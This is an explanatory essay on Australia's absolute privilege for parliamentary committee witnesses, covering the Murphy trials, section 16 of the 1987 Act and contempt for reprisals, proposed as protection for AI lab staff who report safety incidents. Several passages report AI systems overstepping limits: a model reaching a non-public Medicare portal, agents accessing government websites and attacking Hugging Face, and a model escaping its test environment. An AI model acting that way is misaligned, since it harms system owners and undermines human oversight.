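# Absolute privilege for witnesses before parliamentary committees: the Australian rule as a model for AI lab staff who disclose safety incidents

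## What parliamentary privilege is, and why lab employees might need it

Parliamentary privilege is the set of legal immunities and powers that let a legislature do its work without interference from courts or outsiders. The best-known part is freedom of speech in debate, which means nobody can sue or prosecute members of parliament for what they say in the chamber. In Australia the same immunity covers anyone who gives evidence to a parliamentary committee, including employees of companies that develop frontier AI models (the labs). Some of these employees know about safety incidents that legislators would like to hear about. A safety incident is an event in which an AI system, or the way a lab handled it, caused harm or a serious risk of harm.

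Parliamentary privilege is an exemption from the ordinary law. The Australian Parliament prefers the word "immunity" in *Parliamentary privilege*, a chapter of the Senate's manual of practice, because "privilege" can mislead newcomers who know it as a word for a perk. The exemption exists for the sake of the institution, and witnesses receive it because the committee needs to hear what they know. A resentful former employee therefore has as much protection as a conscientious one.

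### How committees gather evidence, and where the evidence about AI is

The Australian Senate refers most of its inquiries to committees. A committee gathers evidence from people who know about the subject, usually by inviting them to send a written submission and then answer questions at a hearing. The Senate's *Rights and responsibilities of witnesses before Senate committees* lists what a committee owes its witnesses: reasonable notice, the terms of reference, a statement of the matters it expects to raise, and the chance to make a written submission before appearing. Once the committee receives a submission, it belongs to the committee, and its writer may not release it until the committee authorises publication.

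A committee usually invites witnesses, but it can also summon them, order them to produce documents and insist on an answer. A witness who refuses without a reasonable excuse risks a finding of contempt of Parliament, which is an improper interference with a House, committee or member that the House itself may punish. Summonses are rare because few people turn down an invitation. A witness who volunteers has the same immunity as one who is summoned. Some witnesses ask for a summons because they think it gives them greater legal protection, and committees agree, but the Australian Parliament describes this belief as mistaken in the manual's chapter on witnesses.

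In June 2026 one of OpenAI's experimental models reached a non-public portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it from an email to a public inbox. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the joint parliamentary committee on artificial intelligence for the company's models accessing government websites, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report.

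At the same hearing, Anthropic told the committee that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. Members could question that answer but not test it, because Anthropic held the transcripts. Labs also hold much of what a legislator would want to know about a safety incident, including the logs, the alerts from monitoring tools, and the messages in which staff argued about what to do. Outside experts see only what a lab shows them. When OpenAI asked two research firms to study an attack by its agents in the summer of 2026, it confined them to one week of events, and its own report omitted the prompt that its researchers had given the agents, as Forlini found in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

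A committee can order a company to hand over documents, but it has to know which ones to ask for, and an employee is often best placed to tell it. Some legislators have begun to look for such people. The speaker of the New York City Council urged AI whistleblowers to testify and asked Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic in September, to appear on 5 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

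### What an employee risks by speaking

Without any special protection, an employee who accepts such an invitation could face several kinds of trouble, some of them at the same time.

A manager criticised in the testimony might sue the witness for defamation, the civil wrong of publishing a statement that damages someone's reputation. Truth is a defence, but in Australia and England the defendant has to prove it, and the evidence may be on the lab's servers.

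The lab might sue for breach of contract. Lab staff commonly sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal the employer's information during or after their employment. Some have also signed a non-disparagement clause, which forbids even true criticism of the employer. Accuracy doesn't help the employee in such a suit, because more exact testimony makes the breach clearer.

Even without a contract, the laws of confidence and trade secrets restrict what people may do with certain information. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A training method or the layout of a lab's computing systems might qualify. These laws are a particular problem for safety testimony, because a useful account of how a model got out of its test environment may have to describe that environment.

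Some disclosures are crimes. Statutes that make it an offence to disclose a class of information, known as secrecy provisions, could cover work that a lab does for a government. An engineer may also commit a computer offence before she tells anyone anything, by copying logs from a system she had no authority to open.

Lab employees who raise safety concerns may also risk their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information, according to Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They also argue that the dismissals will make safety staff afraid to raise concerns,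 and OpenAI has publicly responded to that claim, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). A former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has also sued, saying he was fired for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

The OpenAI case is hard to judge from outside because, when Nolan wrote *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), nobody had made public exactly what the researchers shared or with whom. But she quotes a legal comment from Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, that is useful whatever the facts are. He says existing law generally protects California whistleblowers from dismissal when they disclose to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not when they disclose to private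 third parties or the press. On that view, an employee's protection depends heavily on who receives the disclosure. Parliamentary privilege depends on the recipient much more strongly.

Employees who are dismissed can lose more than a salary. Many lab employees receive much of their pay as equity, and OpenAI's exit agreements once put departing employees' vested equity at risk if they refused to promise not to criticize the company. There are also few frontier labs, and a researcher dismissed from one for speaking out may find the others wary of hiring them. This harm to job prospects is probably the hardest for any law to address, because employers seldom have to explain why they did not hire someone.

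### Absolute and qualified privilege

Lawyers distinguish two levels of protection for damaging statements. Qualified privilege is a defence that the speaker loses by acting from malice or another improper motive. Absolute privilege is an immunity that applies even if the speaker is proved to have acted maliciously, said something false or breached a duty.

According to the Australian Parliament, a senator who gives a journalist the draft transcript of her own speech may have qualified privilege. That defence would fail if the person she attacked in the speech could show that she passed it on out of spite. An English court applied the stronger kind, absolute privilege, in *Goffin v Donnelly* (1881), when it held that a witness could not be sued for slander over evidence given to a parliamentary committee.

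If a lab employee had only qualified privilege, a claim against them could go to trial over their motive, and the lab's lawyers could ask about a missed promotion, a quarrel with a supervisor or a job offer from a competitor. The employee might win but still spend a year and a great deal of money on the trial. Absolute privilege makes motive irrelevant, so a claim based on the employee's evidence to the committee should fail at the outset.

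The privilege also extends well beyond defamation. According to the Australian Parliament's *The privilege of freedom of speech*, it covers copyright infringement and acts that could otherwise be punished as crimes, such as breaching a secrecy provision. It should also protect against a claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement, because the lab would have to rely on what its employee told the committee, and that evidence cannot be used against the employee in any court or tribunal.

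This immunity covers a junior engineer giving evidence at a hearing just as it covers a member speaking in debate. It rests on article 9 of the English Bill of Rights of 1689, which bars courts from impeaching or questioning proceedings in Parliament, and which became part of Australian law through the Constitution. Those proceedings have long included the evidence of witnesses. The House of Commons resolved in 1818 that all witnesses before it or its committees were entitled to its protection for what they said, and Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 now protects witnesses' evidence by statute.

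In the United States, by contrast, the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects senators and representatives but not the people who testify to them, because it refers only to members. Congressional witnesses have only the immunities that Congress has granted by legislation.

Even in Australia, an employee could easily fall outside the immunity. It covers proceedings in Parliament, meaning words and acts in the course of, for the purposes of, or incidental to the business of a House or committee. A witness who repeats her evidence to a reporter outside is no longer taking part in those proceedings, so the immunity does not cover what she tells the reporter. It is unclear whether the immunity covers private approaches to politicians. In 1994 the House of Representatives privileges committee considered the case of a person who had sworn a statutory declaration and given it to a member,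 who later used it in a speech. The committee left it to the courts to decide whether the informant had any protection.

Documents receive broader protection, at least on the Senate's own reading of the law. The Australian Parliament holds that a person who submits a document is protected even if the committee declines to accept it, and that the immunity also covers writing or acquiring the document, provided the person did so in order to submit it. That condition matters a great deal to someone thinking of copying incident logs, because an engineer who saved the files months earlier for her own reassurance would have a weaker case than one who collected them to answer a committee's invitation.

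### Immunity, protection from reprisals, and secrecy

People often call a witness "protected" without saying whether they mean immunity from legal action, protection from reprisals or secrecy of what the witness said. A witness may have one of these without the others, and the Australian Parliament's *Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987* deals with them in separate sections.

Judges apply immunity from legal action. It does not depend on the committee's goodwill or on a finding that the witness behaved well. But it gives no protection against an employer who retaliates without going to court, such as a lab that cancels an engineer's access card the morning after a hearing.

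A reprisal is a penalty or loss that someone inflicts because of a disclosure, and the law deals with it separately from immunity. The Senate may treat a reprisal against a witness as a contempt, and the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 makes it a criminal offence to penalise a witness because of their evidence. The Australian Parliament insists that the power to punish contempts is distinct from the immunities, although both are called privilege. Immunity stops a lawsuit from succeeding, whereas a finding of contempt comes after the harm, and only if somebody investigates, establishes why the employer acted and persuades the relevant House to respond. Even then, punishing the lab does not by itself give a dismissed engineer her job back.

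Witnesses may ask to give evidence in private (in camera), and a committee can leave their names out of its transcripts and reports. The committee decides whether to do either. Committees hear the great majority of their evidence in public, partly because one purpose of an inquiry is to inform the public. Both the committee and the Senate can later publish evidence given in private, and the committee must warn witnesses of this before they give it.

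Giving evidence in camera may not keep a lab employee anonymous. If a committee receives evidence that is seriously damaging to a person or company, it must give them a reasonable opportunity to respond. When the evidence was given in camera, the committee discloses only the damaging statement and as much context as the person or company needs to reply, but in a team of eight people that may be enough to identify the witness.

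So an employee could testify in public with complete immunity from suit and still lose her job the next day, or testify in private and keep her name out of the newspapers but still be identified by her manager. Whether the Australian rule is a good model for AI labs depends on which of the three protections it provides, how well each holds when the evidence includes a lab's proprietary material, and which of them a legislature with a different constitution could adopt.

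## The Murphy trials and the Australian Act of 1987

Australian legislators long assumed that nobody could use a witness's committee evidence against the witness in court. In 1985 and 1986, two judges of the Supreme Court of New South Wales decided otherwise in the trials of Lionel Murphy, a justice of the High Court, Australia's highest court. Parliament overturned their rulings with the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 (the 1987 Act). Section 16 sets out the protection that a lab employee would have when testifying in Canberra, and is the text another legislature would most likely copy.

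### Committee evidence in the Murphy trials

Murphy, a former politician and federal Attorney-General, sat on the High Court of Australia from 1975, according to the court's *Murphy, Lionel Keith*. Prosecutors charged him with attempting to pervert the course of justice. By then two Senate select committees had inquired into his conduct, because the Constitution allows Parliament to ask for a judge's removal. The main prosecution witnesses had testified to the committees, and Murphy had given one committee a written statement. Lawyers on both sides could therefore compare what people said in court with what they had told senators.

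The Senate did not object to witnesses repeating in court what they had told the committees. The Australian Senate (1985) noted that much of the evidence at Murphy's committal hearing, which decided whether he should stand trial, was the same as the committee evidence. The Senate also accepted that a lawyer could prove a bare fact, such as that someone had appeared before a committee on a certain day. But it objected to lawyers using the committee evidence in cross-examination to attack a witness. In June 1985 the President of the Senate, its presiding officer, sent counsel to ask the trial judge to prevent this.

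Mr Justice Cantor refused. The explanatory memorandum to the Australian House of Representatives' *Parliamentary Privileges Bill 1987* (1987) describes what followed. Counsel cross-examined a witness at length on evidence he had given to a Senate committee, some of it in camera, and disputed its truth. The committee had also treated Murphy's statement as in camera evidence, but the prosecution cross-examined him on it and used it to question his truthfulness before the jury. Neither the committees nor the Senate had published this evidence or given it to the lawyers, who in the Senate's view had no right even to possess it. In a separate trial, R v Foord, counsel attacked witnesses' truthfulness and their motives for testifying to the Senate.

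The first jury convicted Murphy on one charge, but an appeal court ordered a new trial. Before the second trial, the Senate objected again to the use of committee evidence. Mr Justice Hunt rejected the objection on 8 April 1986, for different reasons from Cantor's, and the second jury acquitted Murphy later that month.

### How the two judges read article 9

Cantor held that a question in court breached article 9 only if it adversely affected freedom of speech, debates or proceedings in Parliament, and that merely revealing what someone had said there did not necessarily do so. He also thought a judge should weigh any harm to the Senate against the harm to the criminal trial. The Senate's counsel had warned that future witnesses would be reluctant to testify, but Cantor called this argument "somewhat strained and artificial".

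Harry Evans, a Senate official who later became its Clerk, criticised both rulings in papers that the Australian Parliament republished in 2009. He thought courts were poorly equipped to judge how a cross-examination would affect Parliament. He also pointed out that Cantor overlooked the harm to the witness, who faces an attack in court that she would have avoided by not testifying to the committee. Cantor's balancing exercise would be a particular problem for a lab employee, because she has to decide whether to testify before she knows what court case may follow, and no lawyer could tell her how a future judge would strike the balance.

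Hunt's test was easier to apply but left witnesses with less protection. He held that article 9 only prevents anyone from suing or prosecuting a person over what they said in Parliament. Lawyers could still use the person's words to prove an offence committed elsewhere, to show a motive or to discredit them in the witness box. Hunt relied partly on four notorious cases before 1688 in which members had faced proceedings over their conduct in Parliament. He concluded that Parliament had wanted only to stop such cases.

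Suppose a lab sues a former engineer for defamation over a newspaper interview. On Hunt's reading, the lab could not sue her over her committee evidence, but its lawyers could read that evidence to the jury to show that she gave the interview out of malice. In his paper on the ruling, also from the Australian Parliament, Evans warned that ingenious lawyers would bring many such cases. They would need only some conduct outside Parliament as the formal subject of the claim, and could then use the parliamentary evidence to win it.

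Evans also disputed Hunt's history, arguing that immunity from prosecution was already beyond question in 1688, so the broad wording of article 9 would have been pointless if Parliament had wanted only that immunity. Both judges had worried that a broad reading would make it unlawful for newspapers to criticise Parliament, because article 9 refers to "any court or place out of Parliament". Evans replied that the phrase meant courts and other authorities of the state. The 1987 Act later avoided the difficulty by confining its detailed prohibitions to courts and tribunals.

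The judges and the Senate also disagreed about what makes witnesses honest. Hunt thought people were more likely to tell a committee the truth if they knew a lawyer might question them about it in court. Evans thought they would say less, and said that reluctant witnesses often spoke freely once a committee had assured them of absolute protection. Both relied only on experience and common sense. But Hunt's argument assumes that the witness will testify anyway. Evans is probably right about lab employees, who can often decline an invitation to testify or leave out the parts their employer would most dislike.

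Hunt's ruling also alarmed legislators abroad, because article 9 is part of the law in many countries. In New Zealand, the Clerk of the House said people might hold back in what they told select committees, according to the April 1986 newspaper report *Parliamentary privilege might be affected by ruling* (Papers Past).

Another judge of the same New South Wales court soon disagreed with Hunt. In R v Jackson (1987) the prosecution wanted to use a former minister's remarks in the state parliament to help prove that he had taken bribes. The judge refused to admit them and said that Hunt had pared article 9 down to the bare bone. But in R v Saffron a lower court let the defence obtain evidence that a state parliamentary committee had taken in camera. The Australian Parliament maintains that the Murphy rulings never represented the law, but in early 1987 a witness's protection seemed to depend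 on which judge heard the case.

### Which bodies and documents the 1987 Act covers

The President of the Senate introduced the bill himself, which no President had done before, and it became law on 20 May 1987. Section 16(1) declares that article 9 applies to the federal Parliament and has the effect that the rest of the section describes. The drafters chose to declare existing law because the Australian states and many other jurisdictions also rely on article 9. According to the Australian House of Representatives, they did not want to imply that article 9 had only a narrow meaning in places without a similar Act.

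Witnesses' immunity from suit comes from article 9. Section 16 does not expressly bar anyone from suing or prosecuting a witness over committee evidence, because Parliament thought article 9 already clearly did so. But the section makes such a case practically impossible to prove. A legislature whose law does not include article 9 would be wise to enact the immunity expressly as well as copying section 16.

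Section 3 defines a committee as one of either House or of both Houses, including one set up by an Act, or a subcommittee of any of these. This covers the joint committee that questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. A court means a federal, state or territory court, and a tribunal means any other person or body with power to examine witnesses on oath, such as a royal commission.

These definitions leave lab staff exposed in some places where a lab might bring a claim. The 1987 Act does not bind a court in California, where several labs have their headquarters. Employment agreements may also send disputes to private arbitration, and it is unclear whether an arbitrator counts as a "tribunal" under the Act. The Australian Government Solicitor doubts that the word covers someone who can take evidence on oath only because the parties consent. If the definition excludes arbitrators, the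 employee would have to rely on article 9 itself and argue that an arbitration is a "place out of Parliament".

The broad definition of proceedings in Parliament comes from section 16(2), which also lists four examples:

- giving evidence to a House or committee, and the evidence itself;
- presenting or submitting a document;
- preparing a document for the purposes of, or incidental to, parliamentary business; and
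- making or publishing a document, such as a report, by order of a House or committee.

In most doubtful cases, privilege depends on the purpose for which something was done at the time, which courts treat as a question of fact. In O'Chee v Rowley (1997), a Queensland judge remarked that junk mail does not become privileged merely because it is delivered to a politician. The Australian Government Solicitor explains that a memo an official writes for ordinary administration is not privileged, but a copy made at a parliamentarian's request for use in Parliament is. The same distinction probably applies to a lab's incident report and the copy an engineer makes to answer a committee's request.

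The Full Federal Court drew a similar distinction in British American Tobacco Australia v Secretary, Department of Health and Ageing (2011). The government had referred to legal advice in a paper for a Senate committee, and the tobacco company argued that the government had given up the advice's confidentiality by doing so. The court held that the company could not rely on the tabling of the paper in the Senate, which was part of proceedings in Parliament, but could rely on the posting of the same paper on a government website, which was not. Similarly, privilege may not protect an engineer who posts her submission on her own website, even if the committee has already published it.

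In Carrigan v Cash (2016) the Federal Court interpreted the purpose requirement fairly generously. A minister had commissioned a report on a statutory officer's conduct, partly to find out whether the Houses had grounds to ask for the officer's removal. The court held that the immunity covered commissioning and preparing the report as well as tabling it. Because the case concerned a minister, it only indirectly supports extending the immunity to a lab employee who gathers material before a committee asks for it.

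### What lawyers may not do with the evidence

Section 16(3) is the Act's main response to the Murphy rulings. It forbids anyone in a court or tribunal to offer evidence, ask questions or make comments about proceedings in Parliament for any of the purposes listed in its three paragraphs. The explanatory memorandum gives an example for each paragraph, and each example has a counterpart in a dispute between a lab and its engineer.

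Under paragraph (a), nobody may question or rely on the truth, motive, intention or good faith of anything in the proceedings. A lawyer cannot argue that a senator's speech was false in order to show that the senator is untruthful. Similarly, a lab's lawyer could not tell a jury that an engineer had lied to a committee about a failed safety test.

Paragraph (b) covers the credibility, motive, intention or good faith of any person, even where nobody disputes the parliamentary statement itself. If a senator criticises a company outside Parliament, the company cannot use her Senate speeches to show malice. The engineer who gave a newspaper interview has the same protection. The lab may still sue her over the interview, but it must prove malice without using her committee evidence.

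Under paragraph (c), nobody may draw inferences or conclusions wholly or partly from the proceedings, or invite a court to draw them. The memorandum gives the example of a lawyer using a member's speech to suggest that the member's conduct elsewhere was part of some illegal activity. If police charged an engineer with copying incident logs without authority, the prosecutor could not ask the jury to infer from her committee testimony that she had copied them, but could still try to prove it from the lab's access records.

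Read literally, paragraph (c) covers almost any use of parliamentary proceedings as evidence, because lawyers normally offer evidence so that a court will draw a conclusion from it. In Coleman v Sellars (2000), a judge observed that section 16(3) comes close to forbidding any discussion of parliamentary proceedings in court. Courts have accepted some exceptions, such as using the Senate's journals to prove that a senator was present on a certain day. The Australian Government Solicitor finds no unifying principle in the cases, however, and advises lawyers to assume that the section applies as written.

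Section 16(3) applies even when parliamentary proceedings have been publicly reported. In Amann Aviation v Commonwealth (1988), the Federal Court held that offering a newspaper report of Senate proceedings as evidence breached the section, just as offering the official transcript did. Lawyers may not use a witness's evidence to Parliament in the witness's favour either. If one party could rely on it, the other would have to be able to challenge it, and the court would be judging what had happened in Parliament. The privilege belongs to Parliament, so the witness cannot waive it, and since 1987 Parliament probably cannot either.

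### In camera evidence and the exceptions

Section 16(4) gives stronger protection to in camera evidence because of what happened in the Murphy trials. A court may not admit evidence about unpublished in camera testimony for any purpose, or order anyone to produce a record of it. A certificate from the committee's chair is enough to show that the evidence was taken in camera, unless someone proves otherwise. This bar ends if the committee or its House publishes the evidence, but section 16(3) still applies.

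The bar on documents covers a document that somebody prepared to submit to the committee, such as an engineer's written account of an incident. It probably does not cover an attached log that the lab's systems generated months earlier. A court could therefore order the lab to produce that log from its own servers, even if the committee had received a copy in camera.

Section 16(5) allows courts to consult the published parliamentary record when they interpret an Act or answer a question under section 57 of the Constitution, which deals with deadlocks between the two Houses. Neither exception is likely to affect a lab employee much.

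Section 16(6) lets lawyers use parliamentary evidence in a prosecution for an offence against the 1987 Act, such as penalising a witness, or against an Act that establishes a committee, such as giving that committee false evidence. A prosecutor could hardly prove that a lab had punished an engineer for her evidence without referring to it. Fairness may then require letting the defendant challenge that evidence, and the Australian Parliament concedes that it weakened its own immunity here, perhaps unwittingly. An engineer whose complaint leads to a prosecution may therefore still hear the lab's lawyers attack her testimony.

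The exception applies only to prosecutions, so it would not help the engineer if she sued the lab. To win a claim that the lab dismissed her for testifying, she might need the court to infer the lab's motive from what she told the committee. Section 16(3) appears to forbid that inference, even though the privilege was supposed to help her. She might still prove only that she testified, and use the lab's internal messages to show why it dismissed her.

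### When a committee is properly constituted

The witness's protection also depends on the committee's status. The Australian House of Representatives' *Witnesses* advises that a committee should be properly constituted during a hearing, so that nobody can doubt that privilege applies. To be properly constituted, the committee must be validly appointed, have a quorum and have authority to inquire into the subject.

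A House can appoint a committee by motion or through its standing orders, and Parliament can establish one by an Act. A Senate committee that appoints a subcommittee must name its members and refer specific matters to it. According to the Australian Senate, a committee may not form a subcommittee from whichever senators happen to attend a hearing.

A Senate committee may inquire only into matters that the Senate has referred to it, either by a specific resolution or through the standing orders, and the terms of reference set out these matters. An engineer who talks about something else at an authorised hearing is probably still taking part in the committee's business. She would be in a weaker position if the Senate had never authorised the inquiry.

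A Senate committee has a quorum when a majority of its members are present. According to the Australian Senate's *Standing and Select Committees*, two senators are also enough if the government's leader in the Senate nominated one and the opposition's leader nominated the other. Until 2002 the chair had to suspend any meeting that lost its quorum. Now the meeting continues unless a senator points out that the quorum is missing, so a witness probably does not lose her protection when some senators leave. If a senator does so, the committee has to suspend the hearing, and the witness should stop giving evidence until it resumes.

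If a committee acts without its House's authority or against the standing orders, its actions are probably not part of proceedings in Parliament, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Interacting with parliamentary committees* (2017). A witness would then probably have no absolute privilege. She might have qualified privilege against a defamation claim, but that would not protect her from a claim that she had broken a confidentiality agreement. The same briefing warns officials not to reveal defamatory or self-incriminating information in these circumstances, which is sensible advice for lab staff too.

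Because privilege requires a proper hearing, it is risky for a committee to gather information in informal conversations. Watson (2024) gives privilege as one reason committees must constitute and record their proceedings formally. *Informal Evidence in Committee Inquiries* (2025) argues that committees should use more informal evidence to hear from a wider public, but counts protecting witnesses among the practical difficulties.

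A summons does not cure any of these defects. It also does not add to the privilege of a witness before a properly constituted committee, because section 16(2) covers her evidence regardless of why she came or whether she took an oath.

Since 1987, the rules on how courts may treat committee evidence have been the same for summoned and invited witnesses. Hunt had given some support to the mistaken belief that a summons adds protection when he suggested that he might have ruled differently on a witness who had been compelled to testify. Evans replied that people who accept an invitation usually know the committee can compel them if they hesitate, so it is unrealistic to call them volunteers.

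A summons does have other uses. Under section 14 of the 1987 Act, on a day when a committee requires a person to attend, she need not appear in court and cannot be arrested in a civil case. A summons may also help an employee bound by a confidentiality agreement, since many such agreements allow disclosures required by law. She could reasonably request a summons for that reason, though it would not make her evidence any more privileged.

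### The evidence that courts lose

The main objection to the 1987 Act is that it keeps relevant evidence from courts. Suppose a witness tells a committee that an alarm sounded before a model escaped its test environment, and later tells a jury that there was no alarm. Normally a lawyer could confront the witness with the earlier statement. Section 16(3) prevents this, even if jurors saw the hearing on television.

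Some senators raised this objection while the bill was before them. They considered an exception that would have let lawyers compare a witness's two accounts, but only to show that the account in court was unreliable. The Australian Parliament records the conclusion that any such exception would undermine the whole bill. If the defence used the committee evidence to discredit a witness, the prosecution would need a chance to respond, perhaps by arguing that the senators' questions had been misleading or biased. The court would then be examining how the committee had conducted its hearing, which article 9 forbids. This seems a good argument against even a narrow exception, because letting the other side respond would widen it in practice.

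The Senate's manual adds that committees do not follow the rules of evidence. Members may ask a witness for opinions, suspicions and doubts, or for answers that incriminate her, some of which a court would not otherwise admit. This applies strongly to AI incidents, where a committee may ask an engineer to guess why a model behaved as it did, and she might reasonably change her mind after seeing more logs.

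The manual's comparison with legal professional privilege is less convincing. That privilege keeps a client's conversations with a lawyer out of court, even when they would reveal the truth, because people need to speak frankly to their lawyers. But those conversations are private, while most committee evidence is public. The 1987 Act therefore stops lawyers in court from pointing out a witness's contradiction that anyone else is free to point out.

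When the loss of evidence would make a case seriously unfair, the court can halt it by ordering a stay of proceedings. Courts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain have recognised this remedy, but they order a permanent stay only as a last resort, when they cannot cure the injustice in another way. A stay may protect a defendant from an unfair verdict, but a person with a good claim against a lab would lose the chance of a judgment.

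Litigants have also challenged section 16 itself. The Federal Court upheld it in Amann Aviation as a valid declaration of the earlier law. In Laurance v Katter (1996), however, the plaintiff in a defamation case wanted to support his claim with a statement made in the House of Representatives. Two judges of the Queensland Court of Appeal appeared to think the court should either read section 16 narrowly or hold it invalid. One of them, Justice Davies, would have applied section 16(3) only where using the evidence impeached Parliament's freedom of speech. Like Cantor's test, his approach would have left each trial judge to decide how much protection a witness had.

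An appeal in the case went to the High Court, but the parties settled in 1998. The appeal did not go ahead (Campbell, 1999, *Parliamentary Privilege and Admissibility of Evidence*), so the High Court never ruled on the Queensland judges' reasoning. The Supreme Court of South Australia rejected that reasoning in Rann v Olsen (2000), another defamation case. It held that judges should give section 16(3) its ordinary meaning. It also rejected arguments that the section was inconsistent with the separation of legislative and judicial power or with the Constitution's implied freedom of political communication. The Full Court of the Supreme Court of Victoria followed Rann v Olsen on the meaning of the section in R v Theophanous (2003).

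These cases could affect an engineer who tells reporters after a hearing only that she stands by her evidence. The lab would need the transcript to show what that evidence was. In the Senate's view, the 1987 Act forbids the lab to use the transcript for that purpose, though the Queensland judges' approach could have allowed it. The later rulings favour the engineer, but she would be safer saying nothing about her evidence outside the committee room.

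### Cases against the lab

Section 16(3) also makes it harder to use testimony about a company to prove a case against it. For example, an engineer might tell a committee that her lab released a model despite failed safety tests, and a hospital might later sue the lab for damage the model caused. The hospital could not offer her evidence as proof, because it would be relying on the truth of proceedings in Parliament. If it did so and won, the lab could appeal. In Commonwealth v Vance (2005) an appeal court set aside a judgment because the trial court had unlawfully admitted evidence from a parliamentary committee.

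The lab's own statements to the committee have the same protection. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to the Australian committee in October 2026, his apology became part of proceedings in Parliament, so a claimant could not present it to an Australian court as an admission of fault. If a lab's executive gave a committee a false assurance, a regulator could not use that assurance in court to show that the company had misled the public. A legislature that adopts the rule to protect whistleblowers will give their employers the same immunity.

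The facts can still be proved in court. The Australian Government Solicitor points out that a party can summon a committee witness and ask her the same questions again, as long as nobody refers to the committee. The parties can also agree on a fact without mentioning Parliament. The hospital could ask the court to order the lab to produce its test results, and the judge could make a finding on that evidence even if the finding contradicted what someone had told senators.

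Outside the courtroom, the hospital's lawyers can read the transcript to learn which documents to demand, and a regulator can read it and decide to investigate. The regulator would have to be more careful if it later used a legal power to question the lab's staff on oath, because it might then count as a tribunal under section 3.

The engineer bears much of the burden of these substitutes. She may have to give her account again, and the lab's lawyers can cross-examine her on everything except her committee evidence. If she testified in camera, the hospital may not know she exists, and section 16(4) prevents it from using the courts to find out what she said.

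Committees can limit how much evidence the courts lose by being careful about what they accept. When evidence bears on a court case or a possible crime, the Australian Senate allows a committee to suggest that the person take it to the court or the police, and tells committees to consider the risk of creating more material that courts cannot examine. A lab employee may not welcome that suggestion, because what she tells the police or a claimant's lawyer has no parliamentary privilege, even though her information could do more to hold the lab to account in court.

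## How the Senate has dealt with reprisals and false evidence

Section 16 of the 1987 Act does not stop a lab from dismissing a witness. She depends for protection from reprisals on the criminal offence in section 12 and on each House's power to punish contempt. The Senate also relies on its contempt power against witnesses who lie. It has rarely found anyone in contempt over a reprisal and seems never to have done so over false evidence. That should worry both an engineer who plans to tell the truth and a manager whom a witness might falsely accuse.

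### The criminal offence and the contempt power

Section 12 of the 1987 Act forbids anyone to influence a witness's evidence, or persuade a witness not to give it, by threats, bribes or other improper means. It also forbids penalising or injuring a person, or depriving them of a benefit, because of evidence they have given or propose to give. This clearly covers dismissal, and would probably cover cancelling an employee's unvested equity. Because the section also covers evidence not yet given, a lab could commit the offence by dismissing an engineer for accepting a committee's invitation.

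The maximum penalty is six months' imprisonment or 50 penalty units for a person, and 250 penalty units for a corporation. A penalty unit, the amount used to calculate federal fines, was worth A$330 from November 2024 and rises periodically with inflation. At that value, the maximum fines are A$16,500 for a person and A$82,500 for a corporation.

No one appears ever to have been prosecuted under section 12. One reason may be that the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt why the employer acted, and employers can usually offer another explanation. The Senate may also prefer to handle complaints itself. It could pursue someone for contempt over acts that were also prosecuted in court, but the Australian Parliament notes that this has never happened.

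Section 7 allows a House to punish contempt with up to six months' imprisonment or a fine, but not both. The maximum fine, unchanged since 1987, is A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a corporation, which is a negligible amount for a frontier lab. The finding of contempt might matter more. The Australian Parliament points out that it can damage a reputation, and a lab that wants government contracts may care about that.

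The Australian Senate's *Procedures to be observed by Senate Committees for the protection of witnesses* require a committee to take all reasonable steps to establish the facts if it has any reason to believe that someone has penalised or threatened a witness. A senator can then write to the President of the Senate, who decides whether a motion to investigate should take priority over other business. The President must consider whether the act tended substantially to obstruct the Senate and whether another remedy is available. A dismissed engineer who could sue her employer might therefore find it harder to get the Senate to investigate.

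If the Senate agrees to the motion, its Privileges Committee investigates. Everyone involved may bring a lawyer, cross-examine witnesses whose evidence concerns them, and comment on the findings before the Senate sees them. The Senate then votes after seven days' notice. These safeguards are reasonable when the accused could go to prison, but a witness who has lost her salary may wait a long time for a result.

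### Witnesses who suffered for their evidence

The Australian Senate's *Committee of Privileges Reports 1966–June 2022* summarise the committee's findings and the Senate's response to them. In the 21st report (1989), the committee found that two men had treated a witness, M. Pope, adversely after he gave evidence to an inquiry into the administration of Aboriginal affairs. It held that each had committed a contempt, although not a serious one, and recommended no further action because they had apologised. The finding still helps other witnesses because the committee held that the men had acted only partly because of Pope's evidence, which means that an employer with mixed motives can commit a contempt.

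The 42nd report (1993) concerned a person who gave evidence in a private capacity to the committee on corporations and securities and later faced six charges. The Privileges Committee found that laying one of them, charge F, was a contempt because it penalised the witness for the evidence and could deter others from testifying. It found no contempt in the other five. The Senate endorsed the findings and imposed no penalty, but resolved that senior public servants should study how Parliament works. If a lab gave several reasons for disciplining an engineer who had testified, a similar inquiry might find only some of them improper, and the others could be enough to end her employment.

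In the 50th report (1994), the committee found that somebody had threatened a witness by telephone. It called this a serious contempt but could not identify the caller. It also found that the witness had suffered a penalty or injury, but could not establish whether his evidence was the cause. It asked the head of the Australian Customs Service to circulate the report to all senior customs officers.

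The 85th report (2000) is missing from the list of contempts in the Senate's manual of practice. It concerned a shire council officer who interfered with a colleague and penalised them for taking part in a committee's proceedings. The committee again found a contempt, and the Senate again imposed no penalty.

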